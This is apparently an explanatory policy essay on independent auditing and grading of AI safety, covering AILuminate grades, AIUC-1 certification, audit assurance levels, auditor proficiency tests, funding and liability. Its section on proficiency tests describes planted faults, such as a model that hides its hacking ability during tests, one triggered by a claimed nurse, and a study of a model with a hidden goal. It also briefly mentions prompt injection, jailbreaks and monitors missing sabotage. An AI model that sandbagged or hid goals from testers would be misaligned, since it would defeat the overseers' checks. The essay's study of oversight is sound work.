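In January 1998, Los Angeles County began giving restaurants letter-grade cards to display to customers. An A required at least 90 points out of 100 in a hygiene inspection. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that inspection scores rose, customers began to respond to differences in hygiene, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20%. The fall in admissions mattered most, because inspectors could have raised the scores just by grading more generously.

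That result has not held up well. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, used better data on illness. They point out that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history hit southern California before grading began, so illness would have fallen afterwards anyway. Nearby counties that had not changed their grading showed the same apparent improvement. Their criticism does not refute the rise in inspection scores, but there is now little evidence that the cards prevented illness.

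Crash ratings have a better record. Euro NCAP, a European programme backed by governments, motoring clubs and consumer groups, has published star ratings for cars since 1997. Its tests go beyond the legal minimum. Carmakers at first complained that no car could earn four stars, which was then the highest rating for protecting adults, but a Volvo did so within months.

Lie and Tingvall (2002), in *How Do Euro NCAP Results Correlate with Real-Life Injury Risks?*, found that in two-car collisions, cars with three or four stars were about 30% safer, for serious and fatal injuries, than cars with two stars or no rating. The stars therefore reflected real differences in safety, but it is harder to know how much of the improvement in cars they caused, because the EU introduced compulsory crash tests at around the same time.

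Diners and drivers also have a personal reason to care about the grade. An employer buying hiring software has less reason to care, since the software's mistakes mostly harm applicants.

### How AILuminate grades a chatbot

The most developed grading scheme for AI safety is AILuminate, from the nonprofit consortium MLCommons. It covers 12 hazards, including violent crime, self-harm, hate and defamation. The official test has 12,000 hidden prompts in each language, and developers can practise on another 12,000 public ones. A panel of AI judges decides whether each reply breaks the benchmark's rules.

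*AILuminate* (2025), a technical paper on the benchmark, explains how the results become a grade. MLCommons calculates the share of replies that break the rules, then divides it by the share for a "reference system". The reference is the second-best score among fairly open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. The table assumes that the reference system gives harmful replies to 2% of prompts, or 240 out of 12,000.

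| Grade | Share of harmful replies compared with the reference | Harmful replies out of 12,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | No comparison; at most 0.1% of all replies | 12 or fewer |
| Very Good | Half or less | 13 to 120 |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times | 121 to 359 |
| Fair | 1.5 to just under 3 times | 360 to 719 |
| Poor | 3 times or more | 720 or more |

The standard should rise as small open models improve. If the reference fell from 2% to 1%, a chatbot with 120 harmful replies would drop from Very Good to Good without having changed. A rising standard makes it harder for old products to keep high grades, but it would be awkward in a law requiring a grade of Good, because a company could not know next year's standard. Lawmakers could solve this by keeping the reference constant for a set period.

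The AI judges are another source of error. MLCommons prefers a judge that wrongly flags safe replies to one that misses harmful ones. These false flags can lower a chatbot's grade, although the paper is partly right that they do little damage because they also raise the reference system's score. Suppose the judges wrongly flag 1% of safe replies. A chatbot that gives harmful replies 0.4% of the time, against 1% for the reference, should get Very Good. But the measured rates would be about 1.4% and 2%, a ratio of 0.7, so it would get Good. At that error rate, even a perfectly safe chatbot could not earn Excellent. According to the paper, a result's margin of error can also span several grades.

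MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists grades for 15 systems. None earned Excellent, four earned Very Good, eight Good, two Fair and one Poor. Two models from the French company Mistral got Fair on their own and Good with a filter on their output, so a company can raise its grade by adding a safeguard.

The benchmark covers much less than readers might infer from its grades. It tests one reply to one prompt at a time, so it would miss a chatbot that gives in after twenty messages. The prompts simulate users with at most moderate knowledge. The benchmark counts medical advice without a disclaimer as a violation but does not test whether the advice is accurate, so a wrong drug dose followed by "ask your doctor" could count as safe.

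MLCommons has a separate draft benchmark for jailbreaks, which are attempts to get round a model's safeguards. It found that all 39 models it tested did worse under attack than in ordinary use. But the draft results do not name the models, so a buyer cannot use them to choose one.

In February 2026, MLCommons (2026) announced a plan to turn its AILuminate benchmark into a service with practice tests, official tests and a risk label for non-specialists. It argued that ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, requires sound procedures but specifies no measurements to show that a model's risk is acceptable. A law could fill that gap by requiring a minimum AILuminate grade, at least for the kinds of harm the benchmark covers.

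### AIUC-1 and the certification of AI agents

AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents that leads to a certificate instead of a grade. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells certification, auditing and insurance, developed it with the law firm Orrick, the Cloud Security Alliance and the research organisation MITRE. According to the assessment firm Schellman, AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate, while Schellman gathers the audit evidence. Testing continues every quarter.

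In August 2026, KPMG (2026) announced a certificate for aIQ Capture, an agent it had developed. The agent had undergone more than 900 tests for problems such as false statements and prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into material the agent reads. The strength of such evidence depends on how many tests cover each danger. If an agent passed all 900 tests for a single danger, the tester could be 95% confident that its failure rate was below about 0.3%. If the agent passed all 900 but they were split equally among nine dangers, the tester could be 95% confident only that the failure rate for each was below about 3%.

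In October, AIUC and the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) announced a joint offering that they describe as the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). Desai explains that the offering pairs AIUC-1 with a SOC 2 examination, the data protection audit at issue in the Delve case.

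The combination addresses a common weakness in the earlier case histories, where auditors examined documents instead of the product. A company would gain less from inventing a safety test record if somebody else tested the agent every three months. The SOC 2 half would still depend on how careful the auditor was. Desai calls the offering promising but warns that better methods cannot guarantee credible results without competent, independent assessors.

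### Four levels of depth for an audit

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion. Their cost estimates are very uncertain, and their dates for the two highest levels assume that significant investment begins soon.

| Level | Length | Rough cost | When it might be feasible (estimate from January 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
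| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already feasible |
| 2: moderate | At least several months | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3: high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4: very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

A company might claim that its model cannot help criminals break into computers and that it has told the auditor about every model it runs.

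At level 1, the auditor tests several versions of the model from outside, with the safety filters on and off, and interviews a few key staff. This could reveal that the model writes working attack code in standard tests. But a more skilful attacker might bring out abilities that these tests miss, and the auditor mostly has to take the company's word about its other models.

At level 2, the auditor repeats a sample of the company's tests, reads internal safety documents and interviews staff in several departments. The auditor also confirms that the tested model is the one the public uses. The auditor would probably catch a company that had reported only its most favourable results, but might miss a secret model without safeguards, because the auditor still assumes that the company is not actively deceiving anyone.

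At level 3, several auditors can examine any system or decision and see the inner workings of every model. They track the company's use of computing power, which should expose a large undisclosed training run. Their conclusions still depend on the monitoring equipment, so a company that tampered with it could fool them.

At Level 4, auditors assume that the company may be trying to cheat. Separate audit teams make unannounced inspections, test hardware for tampering and use records that nobody can secretly alter. Brundage and colleagues compare the confidence this would provide to the confidence countries need when they verify an arms control treaty. The auditors should be able to find even fairly small hidden training runs.

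The paper recommends that all advanced AI meet at least level 1 and that the leading companies reach level 2 soon. Illinois's law relies on "best practices", but a law could name a level instead. Even at $1 million, a level 2 audit would cost at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company the Illinois law covers.

An inspector could easily verify much of what the levels require, such as months of work, interviews and access to documents. Skill is harder to specify. Level 2 calls for "extensive, targeted red-teaming", but a mediocre tester could spend months on that without finding much.

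### Proficiency tests for checkers

A regulator could measure checkers' skill by giving them systems whose faults it already knows. It might train one model to give dangerous instructions whenever the user claims to be a nurse, and another to hide its hacking ability during tests. It would also include some models without planted faults, then see which faults each checker found.

In a similar test for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded. The fourth failed, but it could only send the model messages and had no access to its internal workings or training data. A regulator would therefore have to give every candidate the same access, or the test would measure access as well as skill.

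The number of planted defects also matters. If a checker finds each defect independently with probability *d*, its chance of finding at least 14 out of 20 is the sum of C(20, *k*) *d*ᵏ(1 − *d*)²⁰⁻ᵏ for *k* from 14 to 20. C(20, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* defects from 20. The same calculation works for other tests:

| Planted defects | Pass mark | Chance that a checker passes if it finds 80% of defects | Chance that a checker passes if it finds 50% of defects |
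|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 94% | 50% |
| 5 | 4 | 74% | 19% |
| 20 | 14 | 91% | 6% |
| 50 | 35 | 97% | 0.3% |

With five defects, the regulator must either admit half of the weak checkers or reject a quarter of the good ones. Twenty defects separate the two groups much better, but a checker that finds 60% of defects would still pass about 25% of the time, and one that finds 70% would pass about 61% of the time.

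Twenty defects are also too few for detailed grades. A checker that finds 80% of defects on average would find from 13 to 19 in about 96% of tests. If each letter grade covered two defects, the same checker could get an A one year and a C the next.

The calculation assumes that the defects are independent, which may be hard to arrange. Suppose the 20 defects come in five families of four, and a checker that recognises one member of a family recognises them all. The test then has in effect only five defects, and the checker must recognise four of the families to find at least 14 defects. A checker with an 80% chance of recognising each family would pass only 74% of the time, and one with a 50% chance would pass 19% of the time. A regulator would therefore improve the test more by adding new kinds of defect than by adding more of the same kinds.

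It must also penalise false alarms, since a checker that reported every possible fault in every model would find all 20. It should limit retakes, because a checker that finds half of all defects has a 16% chance of passing at least one of three fresh tests.

A checker could work harder in the examination than for its clients, as can people who take the American test for reading cervical smears. The regulator could reduce this problem by secretly planting a fault in a real audit. Because there are only a few large AI developers, the regulator would probably need one of them to cooperate and not warn its auditor.

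### Grade inflation and hidden differences

A high grade means little if everyone gets one. The legal scholar Daniel Ho (2012) found in *Fudging the Nudge* that nearly every restaurant in San Diego had an A. The restaurants did not choose their inspectors, who were public officials, so independence alone does not prevent grade inflation.

AILuminate's moving reference is only a partial remedy because it comes from small open models. Every large commercial model could earn Very Good by giving less than half as many harmful replies as the reference. MLCommons would then have to add higher grades or choose a tougher reference.

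Broad grades can also hide large differences. In the earlier AILuminate table, chatbots with 121 and 359 harmful replies both get Good, although the second fails almost three times as often. One more harmful reply would move the second chatbot down to Fair. Publishing the failure rate and its margin of error next to the grade would help with both problems.

Scores can look similar even without letter grades. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that most recent models scored between 0.90 and 0.98 on HELM Safety, another set of safety tests, and warned that current benchmarks may not be precise enough to tell leading models apart. If these scores were simple pass rates, a model at 0.90 would fail five times as often as one at 0.98. More difficult test cases would make it clearer whether such a gap was real.

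### Training to the test and ageing results

Companies can fit a product closely to a test, as carmakers have shown. In 2016 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American crash-test organisation, tested seven small SUVs that had earned its top rating for crashes involving the front corner on the driver's side. Only one would have earned that rating for a similar crash on the passenger's side. The stronger structures did protect drivers better, but the rating was a poor guide to the passenger's safety.

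MLCommons guards against this by hiding AILuminate's official prompts and by keeping the details of its AI judges secret so that developers cannot use the same judges as a filter and get a perfect score. These measures should stop a developer from memorising answers. They would be less effective against a developer that tuned its model to the style of the practice prompts, if the hidden prompts are similar. New prompts, as suggested earlier for filters, would help to expose such tuning, especially if their writers had never seen the benchmark.

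Governments can also test AI models on data their developers have not seen. NIST launched a voluntary programme to do this in July 2026, according to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026). Its first tasks concern images in quantum science, genomics and public safety, so it does not yet test whether chatbots are safe.

Even a sound result becomes less useful as products and standards change. The Fiat Punto earned five Euro NCAP stars in 2005 and none in 2017, when Fiat was still selling much the same car. AI changes faster than cars do, but Stanford HAI's 2026 report still relied on AILuminate grades for models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024.

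Brundage and colleagues want every audit to state the conditions under which its conclusions hold, and those conclusions to lapse automatically when the conditions change. AIUC-1's quarterly tests are a simpler version of the same idea. A full level 1 audit every quarter would cost $1.2 million to $2.4 million a year, so a regulator might instead require automated tests every quarter and a full audit once a year or after a major change.

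### Graders with ties to the companies they grade

MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among the organisations that have worked on its AI benchmarks. All five have models in the published results, and Google and Microsoft also back the new testing programme.

A fixed formula limits the favours that MLCommons could do for any one client, because once it has chosen the prompts, judges and thresholds, nobody has to decide whether that client deserves a grade of Good or Fair. But companies that help design a benchmark could make it easier for the whole industry, for example by omitting long conversations or expert attackers. AILuminate omits both. Both are also harder to test, and MLCommons states these limits openly, so the omissions are not evidence of improper influence. Before a law relied on the benchmark, people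 who might be harmed and researchers without ties to developers could review what it omits.

Under MLCommons's terms of use, companies may use the AILuminate name only to cite official published results accurately or to refer to the benchmark itself. A law that required a grade should also make companies disclose every official test they take, or a company could repeat the test until it got a lucky result.

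AIUC has more potential conflicts because it maintains the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests and issues the certificate. According to Schellman, AIUC's staff also find gaps in a client's controls and help fix them before certification. The EU's AI Act bars notified bodies from consultancy that could compromise their judgement. A similar rule for AIUC-1 would separate the people who help a client prepare from those who decide whether the client passes.

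On the other hand, a client cannot easily find a more lenient tester if AIUC runs all the tests. AIUC's insurance business could also make it stricter. If it insured the agents it certified, an undeserved certificate could cost it far more in claims than the fee it earned.

Graders who don't depend on the companies can be much harsher. The Summer 2026 AI Safety Index gave none of the nine AI companies it graded more than a C+, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*. Seven experts assessed each company on 37 indicators, and the index averaged their grades. But the experts worked from public documents and companies' answers to a survey, without even the access that a level 1 audit gives. Low grades may therefore reflect poor disclosure as well as poor safety.

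## Who selects, pays and inspects the checker

Grades and proficiency tests can show how good a checker is, but a company that chooses and pays its own checker may still prefer a bad one. Six remedies would change who has power over the checker. Each weakens at least one premise of the race-to-the-cheapest hypothesis but also has a drawback.

| Remedy | Premise it weakens | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
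| Accreditation | A lenient check satisfies the law | Fees and delays, which are hardest on small firms |
| A public overseer of auditors | Outsiders cannot see how good the check was; a lenient check satisfies the law | Scarce experts to do the inspecting |
| Pooled funding | The company pays the checker | A levy or public money |
| Assignment by a third party | The company chooses the checker | Poor matches between checkers and systems |
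| Liability for checkers | The company bears little of the harm, since checkers would pass the cost on in their fees | Expensive insurance and perhaps fewer checkers |
| Testing by public bodies | The company chooses and pays the checker | A large, skilled public staff |

### What accreditation examines

An accreditor reads a certifier's procedures and files, interviews its staff, watches some of its work and returns periodically to check again. It assesses product certifiers against ISO/IEC 17065, which requires them to deal with threats to their impartiality, use competent staff and handle complaints. They may not sell consultancy on the products they certify. Someone who took no part in the evaluation must review the evidence and decide whether to issue the certificate. This last rule would be useful for AI, because a tester who has spent six months with a developer may find it hard to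 refuse it a certificate.

ISO/IEC 42006:2025 is for organisations that certify that a company's AI management system (its policies and procedures for handling AI) meets ISO/IEC 42001. It builds on an older standard for certifiers of management systems and adds requirements specific to AI, including what auditors must know about the technology.

Neither ISO/IEC 42006 nor ISO/IEC 17065 sets a minimum detection rate. A certifier could meet ISO/IEC 42006 and correctly certify that a company reviews its chatbot's test results every month, even if the chatbot encourages self-harm in 1 in 20 conversations. ISO/IEC 17065 is closer to what a safety law needs because it concerns products, but it leaves the product requirements to other documents. The certifier of Grenfell Tower's cladding was accredited under ISO/IEC 17065.

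The standard for testing laboratories, ISO/IEC 17025, is stricter. It requires laboratories to compare their results with those of other laboratories, for instance through proficiency tests, where suitable ones exist. So if a regulator created a good test with planted faults, an accreditor could require AI testing firms to take it without inventing a new kind of accreditation.

### Why the UK put a profession first

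The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) compares three ways to improve the quality of AI checks: certifying or registering the people who do them, certifying the processes they use, and accrediting their firms. The government has chosen to start with the people because it considers the market too immature for the other two approaches.

The roadmap's main objection to certifying processes is that the standards are new and few firms have adopted them, so a certificate "may risk inferring consensus where it does not exist". Firms also combine methods differently for each client, and a certified process is hard to change as methods improve. The roadmap cites the Common Criteria, a scheme for certifying the security of computer products. Approval took six months to a year on average, and the cost put many firms off. Accrediting firms has a similar problem, since there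 are few standards to accredit them against. UKAS, the national accreditation body, was running only a pilot to accredit organisations that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001.

The government therefore planned to convene a consortium. In its first year, the consortium would write a voluntary code of ethics, describe the skills checkers need and list the information they need from clients. A professional certificate or register would come later, perhaps starting with auditors.

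This order makes sense if the main problem is a shortage of skill. Research for the roadmap found no clear route into AI auditing, and found that firms train auditors themselves because relevant courses are expensive and few are of practical use. But a qualified auditor still has a reason to be lenient when the company being audited chooses and pays them, as the old pollution audits in Gujarat showed. A voluntary code can do little about that, but a compulsory register could do more, because an auditor who might lose the right to practise has a personal reason to resist pressure from a client, or from a boss who wants to keep the client happy.

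### An overseer with the power to punish

Accreditors mostly examine whether a firm is fit to do the work. The "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues recommend would also examine the audits. It would be a non-profit body that sets baseline standards and inspects auditors. It could fine them, withdraw their accreditation or refer serious cases for enforcement. Governments would have to approve its standards, but it could pay its staff more than governments do. American precedents include FINRA, which oversees stockbrokers, and NERC, which sets reliability standards for the electricity grid.

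An overseer could itself become too friendly with the industry. Brundage and colleagues propose giving it several sources of funding and a board with many members from outside the AI and auditing industries. Several governments would be able to appoint and remove board members, so that no single government could control the overseer.

The inspections need not be expensive. If six developers each had a $1 million audit every year, repeating all six would cost about $6 million. Finding inspectors would be harder. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on safety evaluations of advanced AI. If there were 300, an overseer that hired 30 would employ a tenth of them, and some would come from the firms it had to inspect.

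Withdrawing accreditation could also be too drastic a penalty to use often. With only four qualified firms, banning one might leave a developer unable to get the audit the law requires. Fines, or a ban on one type of work, would be more credible threats.

Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* cites financial auditing, with its shared standards, licensed accountants and oversight board, as a precedent for AI. Congress passed the main securities laws in 1933 and 1934, almost 70 years before it created the board. Until AI auditors have an overseer, Brundage and colleagues want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund public reports, at least quarterly, on the quality of audits. These reports could embarrass a careless auditor, but the people writing them would have no power to make it open its files.

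### Paying checkers from a common fund

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* points out that many AI assessors are small and could easily become financially dependent on the companies they assess. In other professions, a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees counts as a threat to its independence. If there were only six large developers and all paid the same fee, an auditor that specialized in them would get about 17% of its income from each, even if it worked for all six. It would break the 15% limit however honest it was, while a large accounting firm with thousands of other clients would easily meet it.

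A different payer could solve this problem. Brundage and colleagues list insurers, a fund run by a regulator, business customers in high-risk sectors and a levy on the whole industry. These payers would want different things from a check. An insurer wants an accurate estimate of the losses it covers but has little interest in harms that its policies exclude. A hospital cares whether a model gives its doctors good advice but may care less whether the model could help a terrorist elsewhere. An industry body that ran the levy might favour auditors whose findings did not embarrass its members.

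Suppose six developers each had $2 billion in revenue and paid a levy of 0.1%. The fund would receive $12 million a year, enough for a $1 million audit of each company and a full repeat of every audit.

Pooled funding needs to come with a limit on companies' choice of auditor, because it would achieve much less without one. In the earlier worked example, about two-thirds of what a developer saved by hiring a lax checker came from having fewer defects to fix, and it would save that money whoever paid the fee. Anthropic's June 2026 policy framework combines pooled funding with licences for evaluators. Brundage and colleagues recommend no particular payment model because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work, but they wanted progress towards one by the end of 2026.

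### Letting a third party choose

*The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, a LessWrong essay on New York's advanced AI law, argues that conflict-of-interest rules are not enough if developers choose their own assessors. The Gujarat trial supports this, although it tested the assignment of auditors together with other changes.

Assignment would be less random for advanced AI than it was for factories. Suppose four firms are qualified to test a model for its knowledge of biological weapons. One has sold consulting services to the developer, and another has no spare staff because it is testing a rival's model. The regulator can choose only between the other two. The developer can easily guess which they are, and could offer both of them other work before the regulator decides.

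A regulator may also choose badly, for instance by sending computer security experts to judge a biological risk. It could let developers object to an assessor for stated reasons, such as a lack of expertise or work for a competitor. But it would have to limit the number of objections, because a developer that could reject three out of four assessors would in effect choose the fourth.

### Assessors inside the companies

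In September 2026 the heads of leading AI companies committed to hosting "embedded" assessors, outsiders who work inside a company with much the same access as its employees. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* argues that embedding lets assessors examine risks they cannot see by testing a finished model from outside. For example, they could check whether a company monitors the AI agents that write its code and what those agents have permission to change. GovAI recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear procedure for raising urgent concerns.

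Two companies have since announced arrangements with outside evaluators. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), the company gave six staff members of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access like that of Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

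A company's right to redact matters most when a finding is both damaging and confidential. Suppose an assessor finds that a company's monitoring software misses one kind of sabotage. Publishing the details could help an attacker, but removing the whole finding would hide a serious weakness from customers and regulators. Brundage and colleagues suggest arbitration for disputes over redactions. A company with the final say could label too much confidential, even if it never vetoed a report.

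Who pays the checker also matters. METR has historically refused payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. Brundage and colleagues report that assessment organisations generally rely on a mix of philanthropy and company payments. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum with more than 100 signatories, allows companies to pay evaluators as long as the payment does not depend on the findings. It also calls for evaluators to have full editorial control and no other significant business with AI companies, and for companies to host several evaluators and let them publish their disagreements.

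In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that AEF-1, the forum's older standard for independence, has large gaps. Its employment check does not cover recent jobs, past consulting or pending job offers, and it lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. In a hypothetical example, a company offers its evaluator a job at four times his salary during the evaluation. These gaps could let a company influence an evaluator, but they are not evidence that any evaluator has softened a report. Better rules could close most of them. For instance, California's registry will bar auditors from negotiating a job with a client during an audit.

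Bak-Coleman's point about future access is harder to answer. No law requires Anthropic or OpenAI to host these assessors, so either company could decline to renew an arrangement after a harsh report. An evaluator that needs access to the next model therefore has a reason to soften its criticism, even if it accepts no money. Unlike disclosure rules, a legal right of access could remove that pressure.

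A new Californian bill, Assembly Bill 1, would create something close to such a right. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced it on 7 December and describes it in *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026). Companies that spend more than $100 million a year on research and development for the most advanced AI would have to host embedded evaluators assigned by the state. Developers would also have to assess their models for catastrophic risk before using them internally or releasing them. The state's Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders to contain a serious incident or make a company disclose information about one.

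If the state assigned evaluators, a company could no longer replace a strict one, as it can under the voluntary arrangements. The quality of the evaluators would then depend largely on how the state selected them. The bill still has to pass a legislature that has removed audit requirements from several earlier AI bills.

### Making checkers liable

A checker that had to compensate the victims of defects it missed would have a reason to look harder, no matter who chose it. Langenbucher makes three arguments against strict liability, which would make an AI auditor pay even if it had been careful.

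One is that the standards are unsettled. Accountants broadly agree on what counts as a material error in a company's accounts, but AI researchers and lawyers do not agree on what makes a system "fair". An auditor could make a reasonable judgement and later have to pay damages because a court chose a different definition. Langenbucher also argues that auditors see too little of a system to be responsible for everything. A firm that checks a hiring tool for bias may never examine its security, though customers may assume the certificate covers both. The developer, who can see and change the whole system, can usually prevent harm more cheaply. Finally, unpredictable claims are expensive to insure against, and frightened auditors may demand precautions that cost more than they are worth.

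Where standards are missing, strict liability has one advantage in that a victim would not need to show what a careful auditor would have done. A victim must show this to prove negligence, and for much AI testing nobody has established it.

But many auditors could not pay for the harm. In the worked example, the lax checker was still much cheaper overall when each missed defect cost $2 million, and a small testing firm might not have even that much money. Compulsory insurance could make more money available. The EU's AI Act requires notified bodies to carry it, but Langenbucher thinks this insurance more likely covers claims by the system's maker than claims by people the system harms.

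Liability can also make checks narrower. *Independent Evaluations*, from the US agency NTIA, reports one commenter's view that if auditors are liable for false assurance, audits should stay as close as possible to yes-or-no questions. An auditor takes much less risk by confirming that a company ran a test than by judging whether the test was good enough, which is often what the public most needs to know.

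Brundage and colleagues worry that auditors will refuse the riskiest clients, and that a developer might sue an auditor over an honest report that hurt its share price. They propose a limited "safe harbour" that protects auditors who follow established good practice, as long as victims can still sue someone. This protection is narrower than the immunity in the federal draft bill, which would also cover careless auditors.

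Langenbucher would rely more on transparency. Auditors would publish their general methods, while each client would get a short certificate or score that did not reveal the client's secrets. Rivals and regulators could then criticise a weak method before it caused harm. Langenbucher accepts that publishing methods could take away an auditor's competitive advantage and lock in methods too early, but considers secret methods worse.

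### Tests by public bodies

For the most dangerous abilities, a government could do the testing itself. Stein and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared nine auditing regimes in other industries. They recommend that public bodies take part directly in the evaluations most critical to safety, especially those that examine a model's internals. Under public supervision, private firms could audit governance and security and run tests that don't require access to the internals. Their reasons are that the risk is large, the information is sensitive and developers' claims are expensive to verify.

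Testers who judge whether a model can help design a biological weapon may need classified knowledge that no government would give to a commercial firm. Even the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, says outside assessment may be particularly helpful in classified or highly specialised areas, where developers may lack the data or expertise. It also argues that outside assessments cannot replace a company's own safety work.

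Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction such as the EU or the United States might need hundreds of staff. According to Brundage and colleagues, the UK's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year.

Public testers can't lose clients over a bad result, but governments have their own interests in what the tests find. A government that wants its AI companies to beat foreign rivals may not welcome a report that delays a release. A government that uses a model for hacking may prefer not to publish how well the model can hack. At Grenfell Tower, the council's inspectors approved work on a building that the council owned. A public testing body would therefore need some independence from the ministries that promote or buy AI.

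### The case for mandates before standards

Most of these remedies require somebody to decide what a good checker is. There is a serious argument for making companies buy checks before anyone decides that, because early standards can preserve weak methods. For example, a budget of 1 million tokens per attempt was enough for the hacking agents that governments tested in July 2025, but if a law fixed the budget there, tests could badly underestimate later agents that make use of more.

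Standards can also favour large firms. METR had roughly 21 to 50 staff in early 2026, and Apollo Research had 15 to 20. If accreditation took two full-time staff, that would be a tenth of a 20-person organisation but a negligible share of a large accounting firm. The accounting firm might then win the work because it could handle accreditation more easily, even if the small organisation was more skilled at finding ways to make models fail.

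Strict independence rules would shrink the pool further. Many of the best testers have worked for AI companies or own shares in them, and shares in a private company can be hard to sell quickly. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit, but let other team members hold shares if they disclosed them. Recent employees could do narrow technical work under supervision.

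A loose mandate, however, gives auditing firms paying clients and a reason to train people. Underwriters Laboratories, whose safety mark Fathom cites as a model for AI, began testing electrical products in the 1890s but didn't publish its first standard until 1903. Waiting for standards can also become an excuse for not requiring checks. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed California's two audit laws partly because national and international standards were still developing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported both laws.

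New York City's law on hiring tools has led to few published audits, which shows that requiring employers to hire auditors does not guarantee much demand for good ones. This is a reason to doubt that a loose mandate will produce a good auditing field by itself, although employers could avoid the law too easily for it to be a fair test of every loose mandate.

A mandate that sets no standards for checkers could also fill the field with lenient firms, if they win the first contracts. Langenbucher points out that leniency may be profitable for a new firm, which has no reputation to lose. These firms would then have the most experience when the government looks for experts to write the standards. Underwriters Laboratories is a weaker precedent because it had less reason to be lenient. Insurers funded its early work, and they wanted to know which products would start fires.

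A law can leave test methods open and still set strict conditions for safety checks. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2025) suggests that an assessment's scope and the checker's independence should suit the assessment's purpose, and that auditors should disclose their methods, their assumptions and the version of the system they examined. It also warns against making every check so specific that nobody looks for unexpected problems. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) adds that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people.

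Governments can also increase the number of checkers without lowering standards. The European think tank interface wants the EU's AI Office to accredit evaluators, and the EU and its member states to support new ones with competitions and grants. The UK set aside £11 million for new ways of checking AI. Brundage and colleagues propose training academic researchers as auditors and letting people without accreditation do limited work on an accredited team, which would make it easier for small specialist groups to take part.

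A loose mandate would be strongest if it had an end date. New York's Senate bill comes close, since developers could hire almost any independent verifier until 2029 and only accredited ones afterwards. The early years would be useful only if the state could compare the audits, so auditors would need to record how many tests they ran, on which version and with what access, and give the state an unredacted copy. Illinois will receive only redacted reports, so it may have trouble telling which of its first auditors did good work.
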